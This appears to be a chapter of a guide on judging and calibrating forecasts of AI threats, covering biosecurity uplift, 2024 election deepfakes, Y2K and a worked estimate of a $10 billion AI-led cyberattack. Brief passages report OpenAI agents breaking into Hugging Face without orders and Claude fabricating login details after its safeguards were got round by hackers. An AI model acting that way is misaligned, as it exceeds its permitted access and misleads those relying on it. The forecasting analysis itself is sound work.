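The experts' median estimates of the 2028 risk were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models had the capability. The chance of the capability multiplied by 1.5% can't exceed the 0.3% total, so a consistent forecaster who gave both figures could have put no more than a 20% chance on models having the capability by 2028. The group's medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, because the two middle answers may come from different people, but the rule is a useful check on anyone who gives both kinds of estimate.

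#### What the error doesn't show

The capability arrived earlier than the experts forecast. By their own reasoning, the risk is now nearer 1.5% than 0.3% unless safeguards bring it down, and they estimated that strong safeguards could reduce it to about 0.4%. The 1.5% is itself a forecast and hasn't resolved, so nobody knows whether they were right about the harm.

Outcomes may never show whether the annual risk of such an epidemic is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of a year without one is 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher, so one quiet year favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.997 / 0.985, or 1.01. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour it by ten to one. The two forecasts' Brier scores in a quiet year, 0.00001 and 0.0002, are also too close to tell them apart in practice.

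Researchers can test the step in between, whether AI helps people do the work. In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial that gave some novices access to language models for laboratory tasks and others only the internet. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the main set of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together.

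Within about a year, results showed that experts had underestimated how soon a model could answer a virologist's questions, and that many forecasters had overestimated how much such models would help a beginner in the laboratory. Both results concern mid-2025 models, and the second could change with better ones. The forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would double their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate would rise much less than novices' success because an outbreak also requires someone malicious or careless enough to cause it, the right materials, and a failure to contain it.

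## Telling bias from bad luck

A single missed forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is biased. Before looking for errors in the reasoning, an auditor has to work out how much evidence of bias the misses provide and whether the warning itself helped prevent the harm.

### What quiet years prove

Suppose one forecaster gives a cyber-catastrophe a 20% chance each year and another gives it 2%. A year without one has an 80% chance under the first forecast and a 98% chance under the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, so each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds that the first forecaster is right rather than the second by 0.82.

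| Quiet years | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the 20% forecaster is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 35 | 0.0008 | Less than 0.1% |

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year, because the first forecaster gave a catastrophe ten times the probability that the second did. One catastrophe would cancel out about eleven quiet years.

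The 35 years without a catastrophe since Schwartau's warning are strong evidence against a risk of 20% a year, but very weak evidence about lower risks. Such a period is about half as likely if the risk is 2% a year as if it is 0.2% (a likelihood ratio of 0.53). Even at 2% a year, there would be about an even chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time.

### The rule of three and the 2024 elections

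Doctors have the same problem when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. They can find the highest rate reasonably consistent with that result using the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has probability p each time, the chance that it never happens in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n.

Voters in 72 countries could go to the polls in 2024, according to *AI and the 2024 Elections* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024), an essay on Schneier on Security. Nobody has shown that an AI fake changed a national result, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of this happening is 3/72, or about 4% per election. The 72 refers to countries rather than elections, but *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025) counted 74 national elections, which gives almost the same bound.

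A 4% chance per election is not very reassuring, since it would change about three results on average in a year like 2024. The rule also depends on assumptions that don't hold here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions when a trial records no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Election investigators didn't look very thoroughly. If they would have caught only half of the changed results, the bound doubles to about 8%, and if only one in ten, it rises to about 40%.

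The rule also assumes that every election carried the same risk. No fake could have changed the result of Vladimir Putin's re-election, or of an election in which voters saw no fakes. Asplund and colleagues recorded false information that undermined politicians or the electoral process in 43 of the 74 elections, and for those 43 the rule gives an upper bound of 3/43, or 7%. Only the close contests among them tested whether a fake could change the result. If seven were close, the approximation is too rough to use, and the exact upper bound is 35%.

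The 72 elections all took place in one year, with the same generation of AI tools and some of the same foreign governments trying to interfere. Because they were not independent of each other, they are weaker evidence than 72 elections spread over decades would be. They are also weak evidence about elections in which campaigns have better tools.

The count of zero can be disputed. Euronews (2024) wrote that Romania's annulled election disproved the idea that information manipulation had not severely affected any election that year. The judges' reasons went beyond AI and included unlabelled campaign material (Dobrescu, 2025, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*). Counting Romania as one case out of 72 raises the upper bound to about 6%.

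These corrections all raise the bound, so 4% is too low. But the 2024 elections are still good evidence against very high estimates. If AI fakes changed one result in ten, the chance of seeing no such case in 72 elections would be about 0.05%. Even if investigators missed half of the cases, the chance would be only 2.5%.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

People tend to check forecasts after something terrible has happened, which rewards anyone who always predicts something terrible. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, nearly all between −2 and 2. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, called "the extremist", added 2.5 to each of those forecasts.

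| Average error | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist's errors were about four times as large as the other forecaster's, but counting only the most extreme outcomes made the extremist look better.

Lerch and colleagues use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for the problem that honest forecasters look bad whenever people judge them only on extreme events. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the economists who had predicted it became famous. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public. Higher courts eventually acquitted them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who exaggerates loses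 nothing as long as the disaster doesn't happen, because nobody checks, and gains a great deal if it does.

The Brier score has the same weakness if an auditor selects which years to score. Suppose one catastrophe happens in ten years, and one forecaster says 90% every year while another says 10%. In the year of the catastrophe, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.81. Over all ten years, the first averages 0.73 and the second 0.09.

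Judging forecasters only on quiet years rewards sceptics, because someone who always gives a 0% chance gets a perfect score. Many articles that praised the sceptics after 2024 did this. The remedy is to group forecasts by the probability given rather than by the outcome, for example by counting how many of the events to which a person gave at least a 70% chance came true. For forecasts of size rather than of yes-or-no events, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration.

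### Heavy tails

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few events cause a large share of the total damage. If cyberattacks cost $1 billion in 98 years out of every 100 and $200 billion in the other two, the average is about $5 billion a year. A forecaster who predicts $5 billion every year will be too high in 98 years out of 100 but right about the average, which is the figure an insurer needs.

Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010) found that a data breach ten times as large was about a fifth as common, at every size they looked at. If the cost of attacks followed the same pattern, attacks costing over $100 billion would be about a fifth as common as those costing over $10 billion. Since 1991 there has been one attack over $10 billion, NotPetya, so we would expect about 0.2 attacks over $100 billion in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 82%. We would therefore expect not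 to have seen a $100 billion attack even if one is a serious risk.

Heavy tails can also be an excuse, because a forecaster can always reply that the largest attack hasn't happened yet. Counting medium-sized attacks gives a better test. If the same pattern holds, a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack implies a $10 billion attack about once every ten years, or three or four since 1991. At that rate, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 14%. This is weak evidence that 2% was too high for those years, but it is stronger than the absence of a $100 billion attack alone. The figures are rough because the pattern comes from data on stolen records rather than financial losses.

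### Did the year 2000 warnings prevent the disaster?

A forecast can also fail because people believed it and acted on it. The best-known case is the year 2000 computer bug. To save storage space, early programmers wrote years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Warnings ranged from billing errors to the collapse of society. In a 1998 television interview included in Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038*, the economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 40%. The world economy grew strongly in 2000, so his forecast's Brier score was 0.16.

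Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on Y2K repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States, and very little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite system. The committee judged that the spending was justified.

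There is good evidence that some of the Y2K danger was real, because computers failed before 2000 and in tests. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives several examples. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. Software at an aluminium plant failed on the 366th day of 1996, which shut the plant down and damaged equipment. A sister plant ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control. This was a leap-year fault rather than the year 2000 bug, but the two plants allow a rare direct comparison between one that had a warning and one that didn't.

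There is also good evidence that experts overestimated the danger from embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. The Senate committee reported that in late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail. By the end of 1999, testing indicated a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs are unlikely to explain much of that drop, because the tests were meant to measure how many chips had the fault.

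Countries that did less to fix the Y2K bug should show what would have happened without the repairs. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K Scare*, argues from their experience that most of the repair money was wasted. Italy started late and did little, and British advisers warned travellers to stay away, but almost nothing failed there. Schools and small businesses that had done nothing were fine too.

Others think that Italy was better prepared than it looked. The often-quoted £1.6 million that it spent covered only coordination, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that multinational companies had worked directly with Italian utilities, apparently without anyone telling the government. Western engineers also helped repair Russian power plants. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was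 a hoax* points out that software companies sent their fixes to customers everywhere, including those who hadn't prepared.

Quiggin reasonably replies that if Italy could rely on other people's fixes, Australia could have done the same and saved much of its A$12 billion. He also doubts that shared fixes could have been enough if, as the experts had said, engineers needed to check huge numbers of devices one by one.

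The Y2K warnings seem to have been right about many large payment, control and record-keeping systems, where repairs prevented real failures, but alarmist about embedded chips and social collapse. It is hard to be more exact because almost nobody did serious research on whether the repairs were worth the cost, as Quiggin's *Y2K* noted 25 years later. He adds that hardly anyone on either side has changed their mind.

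### Prevention or error in 2024?

If a measure prevented harm, we should see signs of the danger before the measure took effect, worse results in places that didn't adopt it, and more harm after people drop it. If the forecast was wrong, the harm should be about as rare without the measure.

In 2024, AI companies refused many requests for pictures of politicians. Schneier and Sanders write that OpenAI's tools rejected a quarter of a million such requests, but that these bans made little difference because OpenAI enforced its rules poorly and political use was widespread. Someone whose request ChatGPT refused could also use another program, or pay a few hundred dollars for a fake made without AI. The refusals probably prevented some fakes, but there is no sign that any of them would have changed an election result.

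State laws offer a better comparison. By November 2024, about 20 US states had laws that banned some election deepfakes or required labels on them. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin had such laws, while Georgia and Pennsylvania, also swing states, did not. If the laws prevented serious harm, fakes should have done more damage in Georgia and Pennsylvania, but nobody has shown that they did. The test is imperfect because a video posted in one state can reach voters in the others, and the counts of fakes were national. A federal judge also blocked one of California's laws a month before the vote.

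Some protections have since weakened. Asplund and colleagues note that Facebook and Instagram removed fact-checkers, and describe the big platforms' approach to content as deregulated or openly partisan. AI campaign ads then became far more common in 2026, which fits the idea that rules had held them back. But AI video also became much better and cheaper over the same two years, and Meta had already exempted candidates' own ads from fact-checking before it removed the fact-checkers.

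Prevention may explain some of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome, especially where platforms acted within hours, as YouTube did in Taiwan. There is much more evidence that people's votes are hard to change, and this probably explains most of the gap.

### Errors that inflate a warning

**Detailed stories seem more likely than plain ones.** In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the suspension. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times the first's, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

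Clarke and Knake's scenario of blackouts, burning refineries and thousands of deaths within 15 minutes can lead readers to judge a detailed story more likely than a plain outcome it includes. Any text that describes a long sequence of events and gives one probability for all of it, or none, warrants suspicion. One test is to have some people estimate the probability of the scenario and others the probability of the plain outcome, such as a week-long blackout in several states from any cause. If the scenario gets the higher number, the details have inflated it. Gerd Gigerenzer and others found that fewer people make this mistake when the question asks for a count, such as how many years out of 100.

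The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) described how a risk can come to seem serious because people keep hearing about it, a process they called an availability cascade. Some people repeat the claim because many others seem to believe it, and others keep quiet about their doubts because they don't want to look careless. One case in the paper was Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. After a television report in 1989, schools stopped serving apples, although many scientists thought the danger was small. Kuran and Sunstein relied on case histories, which show that cascades happen but not how often.

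Quiggin describes something similar before 2000, when Australian newspapers reprinted American warnings within days and sceptics with sound arguments got little coverage. A typical sign is a text whose many sources all go back to the same survey or incident. An auditor can trace each claim to its origin and count the independent pieces of evidence. A large share of the election warnings go back to the World Economic Forum's ranking, the Slovak recording and the New Hampshire call. The same test works on reassurance. Several articles that played down the effect of AI in 2024 relied on Meta's statement that under 1% of misinformation involved it.

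Forecasters can mistake capability for harm, usually by inferring what will happen to a country from what a model did in a test. But a capability often exists without the expected harm. Language models beat virologists on a written test, for example, but gave beginners no significant advantage in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI's exam results are very weak evidence about whether it will replace workers. To check for this error, a reader can ask the forecaster for separate probabilities of use and of harm, and then ask how the estimate of harm would change if the capability already existed. If it already exists and the harm hasn't followed, the forecaster needs to explain why.

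We will eventually be able to check one current set of forecasts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each. Among the five risks they considered most severe, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. Even with practical precautions, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance.

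These figures imply a chance of between about 20% and 90% of at least one catastrophe within five years. The upper end, which is almost 90%, assumes that the 24 risks are independent, but they aren't, since one AI-assisted attack could count under several headings. An auditor could ask the same experts for the chance of *any* AI catastrophe by 2030. An answer well below 21.5% would show that they had overestimated at least one of the separate risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

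### Errors that play down a threat

Narayanan and Kapoor list many reasons why estimates of AI risk might be too high but don't discuss reasons why they might be too low. They argue that people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for making policy, but measuring bias requires looking for both kinds of reasons.

Forecasters tend to treat the abilities of today's models as a limit. Forecasts of AI test results made in 2022 were much too low, and longer-range forecasts have since shifted toward faster progress. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for the full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of a question can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years, so the exact years mean little, but forecasts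 from prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier.

The direction of forecasters' revisions can reveal bias, because unbiased forecasters shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. If their dates for new AI abilities keep getting earlier, they have been reacting too little to the evidence. In a text, a warning sign is a present-tense claim about what AI can't do that supports a conclusion about the future, especially if it doesn't name a model or a date. Hutchins's 2023 argument that chatbots couldn't write working malware for beginners was true of the models he was describing, but a forecast with a date, such as "not before 2025", would have held up longer.

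**Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is.** In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave him about a 2% chance overall, but he won. The stages weren't independent, because a candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than people thought and more likely to survive the rest.

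The five steps from making a fake to changing an election can mislead in the same way. If each has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives about 3%. But a fake that has reached millions of people and fooled many of them is probably unusually good, which makes the later steps more likely. If the chances were 50%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, each given that the earlier steps had happened, the result would be 20%. A forecaster should therefore estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded, and add the chances of any other routes to the same harm. A simple check is to split one step in two. If the final probability falls a lot, it depends on how the forecaster divided up the steps.

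**Old false alarms count against a new technology.** False alarms don't make tornadoes any less dangerous, but people respond less to later warnings and sometimes die as a result. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false warnings.

Suppose the risk of a cyber-catastrophe was 1% a year before AI agents and is now either still 1% or 10%. The years without a catastrophe before agents can't help us choose between the two, because the risk in those years was 1% either way. Only the time since attackers began using agents is evidence, and that is about one year. One year without a catastrophe gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91 for 10% against 1%, which barely changes the odds.

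A text makes this mistake if it lists failed predictions but doesn't explain why the same obstacles still apply. Readers can check what prevented the disasters predicted earlier and whether the technology changes it. For AI agents, the first obstacle to check is the shortage of skilled labour that Bateman described. Alarmists have to meet the same standard, because "this time is different" has often been wrong too. They should name the obstacle that has gone and an early sign that would prove it.

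### Who gains from warning and who gains from doubt

People have reasons both to exaggerate threats and to play them down, and research has found the effects of both. Quiggin partly attributes spending on the year 2000 computer problem to incentives. A manager who argued for fixing computers only when they failed had little to gain and could be sued if something broke, while nobody got into trouble for spending too much. Some companies also profited directly. Thomas, who led year 2000 services for the consultancy Deloitte, writes that suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades, and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

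Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles about passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

AI companies can gain when the harm from AI is overestimated or underestimated. Warning about powerful models suggests that their own are powerful, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Reporting that AI did little damage helps them avoid rules. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and social media platforms would like the threats on their sites to look small. A political party attacked in an AI-generated ad has a reason to call the ad a danger to democracy, while the party that paid for it has a reason to call it a joke. Government agencies may want larger budgets, and ministers trying to attract AI investment may want less talk of risk.

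Even careful forecasters have an incentive to lean towards higher numbers when they are unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that under the logarithmic score, which some forecasting sites use instead of the Brier score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Slightly overestimating the chance of a rare event barely worsens the score.

Warning signs include an author who sells the remedy, or a reassuring author who answers only the silliest predictions and never describes a harm that would change their mind. But having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and Thomas's account of the failures is valuable partly because he was paid to find them. An auditor should ask for the data behind the claim, such as the totals Meta didn't publish, and then consider whether they would accept the same evidence from someone with the opposite interest.

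Statements against the author's own interest deserve more weight, but they can be difficult to identify. When Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its coding tool, it admitted that its safeguards had failed but also advertised the tool's capabilities. The report was useful because it included details that weakened the story, such as the small number of successful break-ins and the login details that Claude had made up.

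## Making a calibrated forecast of an AI threat

A forecaster can avoid many of the mistakes described so far by working in a fixed order and writing down each step. The example here is the probability that a single AI-enabled cyberattack will cause more than $10 billion in losses in 2027 or 2028. NotPetya is the only attack widely agreed to have cost that much, so several of the numbers below are judgements. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

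### Settling the question

Losses from ordinary cybercrime quickly add up to $10 billion, so the rules have to define a single attack. In the example, a single attack is everything that one group, or one self-spreading program, does within 90 days. Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem when testing their survey of AI risks, and raised their planned threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

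Losses include repairs, lost business and stolen money that victims don't get back, in 2026 dollars. The estimate must come from a government or from two independent firms that model disasters for insurers. They have until the end of 2029 to publish it because the $10 billion figure for NotPetya became public more than a year after the attack. If any published estimate counted, NotPetya would not be the only case. In 2004 a London consultancy, mi2g, put the damage from the MyDoom email worm at about $38 billion, which other specialists doubted.

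AI's role is harder to define. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, have used several rules for it. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, an incident counts if a person simply tells an AI to cause a disaster, but not if the AI only assists with research while a person stays in control. Another market, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires the AI to be the "primary cause", meaning legally or morally at fault. That would probably exclude an attack in which a criminal directed an AI agent at a victim, because the criminal would be at fault.

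A looser rule for deciding a forecast's outcome leaves more to the judge. The forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), asked whether a language model would be used "in some important way" in such an attack before 2025. The answer was no, and the crowd's forecast was 0.4%. That figure probably dates from near the deadline, when almost no time was left for an attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the crowd forecast in 2023.

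The example uses this rule:

*A government agency, or two security companies that investigated the attack, must report that AI agents broke into most of the victims' systems, or spread between them, without a person directing each step.*

A break-in counts even if nobody ordered it, as when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but a faulty software update doesn't count, even if an AI wrote the faulty code. A commenter on the first market raised the question of faulty updates by asking about the CrowdStrike outage.

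People also have to understand the question in the same way. A critic writing as titotal argued that experts had probably misread one long, complex question in a Forecasting Research Institute survey. The institute changed the wording but maintained that its main findings still stood. An easy precaution is to describe four or five invented attacks to a few people and ask which would count. If they disagree, the rules for what counts need more work.

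### Three base rates

The three reference classes below are all defensible, but they give different chances of at least one cyberattack costing over $10 billion, whether or not it uses AI, in a two-year period.

| Reference class | Record | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|
| All years since Schwartau's 1991 warning | 1 attack over $10 billion in 35 years | 6% |
| Years since 2010, when Stuxnet showed that states could wreck equipment with code | 1 in 17 years | 11% |
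| Attacks over $1 billion since 2017, scaled up | 6 in 10 years, of which a fifth might pass $10 billion | 21% |

The six attacks in the last row are WannaCry, NotPetya, the thefts from the crypto exchanges Bybit and Binance, and the attacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover. The forecast in the fifth row comes from the heavy-tailed pattern that Maillart and Sornette found in data breaches. It predicts 1.2 attacks over $10 billion in those ten years, and there was one.

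The highest rate is almost four times the lowest. Counting only attacks over $10 billion since 2017 would give 19%, but a forecaster who starts in 2017 because NotPetya happened that year has chosen the reference class to get a particular result. The example starts from the middle figure, 11%.

### Adjusting for better AI

All three rates come mostly from years before attackers had AI agents, so the forecaster has to estimate how much AI raises the rate of very large attacks and what share of them would meet the rule about AI's role.

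One source for the first number is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid, which is 1.7 and 2.4 times the 2025 figure. Much of that money is lost to fraud, so the forecast is only weak evidence that destructive attacks will increase. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 is another reason to raise the estimate, while better defences are a reason to lower it. Doubling the rate seems reasonable.

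One argument for a higher rate is that forecasters keep underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. But these errors were about capability, and raising a forecast of harm to correct for them would repeat the mistake of the 2023 election warnings, so the example keeps the doubled rate.

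An 11% chance over two years corresponds to an average of about 0.12 attacks. Doubling that average gives 0.24, which means a 1 − e^(−0.24), or 21%, chance of at least one attack. If AI doubles the number of very large attacks, about half of them wouldn't have happened without it. Some of the others will use AI too, but investigators won't always be able to show it. If 60% of the attacks meet the rule, the forecast is 0.21 × 0.6, or about 13%.

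### Checking with a step model

The second method starts with the attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps for estimating the damage from AI-assisted attacks:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage per success.
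3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose something measurable to track AI's ability, such as a score on a test of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if an AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation that draws each number many times from the range the experts gave.

The result is a distribution of yearly damage, which gives the chance of losses above any threshold. In an invented scenario, 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% succeed, and each success costs $3 million, for an average of $60 million a year. If AI raises this to 150 groups, ten attempts each and an 8% success rate, the average rises sixfold to $360 million, although none of the inputs more than doubled.

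The same structure works for one very large attack:

| Step | Estimate for 2027–28 |
|---|---|
| Attempts to run an AI-led attack on many organisations at once | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt gets into thousands of them | 20% |
| Chance that it does lasting damage before defenders contain it | 15% |
| Chance that losses then pass $10 billion | 15% |
| Chance that investigators confirm AI's role | 80% |

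Multiplying the rows gives an average of 0.07 attacks, or a chance of about 7%. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The answer is very sensitive to the guesses, since adding five points to each of the three middle probabilities raises the chance to 15%.

Some researchers doubt that this kind of model is better than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. Attackers will make many more attempts if attacks are profitable, and defenders will spend more if they are losing money. An expert who gives a single overall figure can allow for both, but a model that multiplies a fixed chain of estimates leaves them out. Experts may also agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, and the model would not show that disagreement.

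The method's developers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each imagine a different attack. Splitting the estimate also shows which step contributes most to the risk, which helps defenders decide what to fix. But they admit that their cyber models assume defences stay the same as AI improves, and that they haven't yet checked the models against real incidents. They plan to use both methods and compare them.

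In the example, the base rates gave 13% and the step model gave 7%. The 7% is probably too low, because the step model leaves out other ways the same loss could happen, such as a single theft larger than the one from Binance. A forecast of 10% is a fair compromise.

The lowest base rate, with no increase from AI and half of the attacks meeting the rule, gives 3%. The highest, with a 2.4-fold increase and 70% meeting the rule, gives 31%. A forecaster should publish the 10% estimate because only a single number can be scored. The forecast should also include the 3% to 31% range to show readers how much depends on the assumptions.

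### Training, teams and averages

The best evidence on how to improve a forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training on topics such as base rates and common biases improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year, teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18, and a 23% improvement would lower it to about 0.15.

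Combining forecasts also helped. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average towards 0 or 100% because each person has only part of the evidence. If several people independently reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence supports a forecast above 70%. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the project's final forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, though those margins also reflect training, teams and recruiting.

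Suppose five people forecast the $10 billion attack and write down 4%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 30% before they talk. The average is 13% and the median is 10%. The median is safer here because one high forecast can't move it much. It would be a mistake to push the median towards zero, for example by raising the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 1 to 9 into 1 to 27, or less than 4%. All five have probably read the same reports, so they have little separate evidence to combine, and the project developed its adjustment on questions that were much less lopsided.

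### Can an AI do the forecasting?

By 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

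The human forecasts in that comparison are old, since the superforecasters made them in 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are much of what makes them good. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A forecast copied from the market gives no new information to a forecaster who has already seen the price. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but both points are correct, though limited.

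A contest with fresh human forecasts gives nearly the same result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters for Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

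It is less clear how well these systems forecast threats. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and that experts think they still trail top superforecasters on such questions. Both human and AI forecasters also struggle to forecast AI progress. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026. It did, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

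The $10 billion question depends on AI progress, so an AI forecaster could share the human experts' blind spot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a regularly updated dashboard showing the median forecast of four leading models. In September the median was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, close to the experts' 0.3%. It rose by a factor of 1.42 when the forecasts were conditional on AI improving faster than each model had forecast. The outcome in 2030 can't show whether 0.47% or 0.3% was the better estimate, but a sudden jump in the models' forecasts would still be worth investigating.

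In the example, a forecaster could have an AI search for incidents, calculate the base rates and repeat the forecast every week. The AI's forecast could then be one of the five in the group, though five runs of the same model would still count as only one forecaster.

### What would change the number

A forecaster should decide in advance what would change the forecast, because almost anything can look like confirmation afterwards. The likelihood ratios in the table, which are also judgements, compare a world where the $10 billion attack happens by the end of 2028 with one where it doesn't.

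| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Forecast changes from 10% to |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents shut down power, water or hospitals for days | 3 | 25% |
| A self-spreading program uses AI to find a different way into each network | 2.5 | 22% |
| An AI-led attack costs more than $1 billion | 2 | 18% |
| AI-assisted attacks fall for six months as companies install fixes faster | 0.6 | 6% |
| 2027 ends without an AI-led attack costing more than $1 billion | 0.7 | 4% |

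The forecast in the last row is lower for two reasons. Half the period would be over, which alone cuts the forecast to about 5%, and a year without an attack would be mild evidence that such attacks are harder than they seemed.

The ratios can't simply be multiplied when the observations overlap. If one attack shuts down hospitals and costs $2 billion, two rows apply, but the second adds little evidence to the first. Multiplying by both ratios would give 40%, which is too high.

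### Forecasts to score later

Several published forecasts of AI threats give numbers and deadlines, so they can be checked later. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

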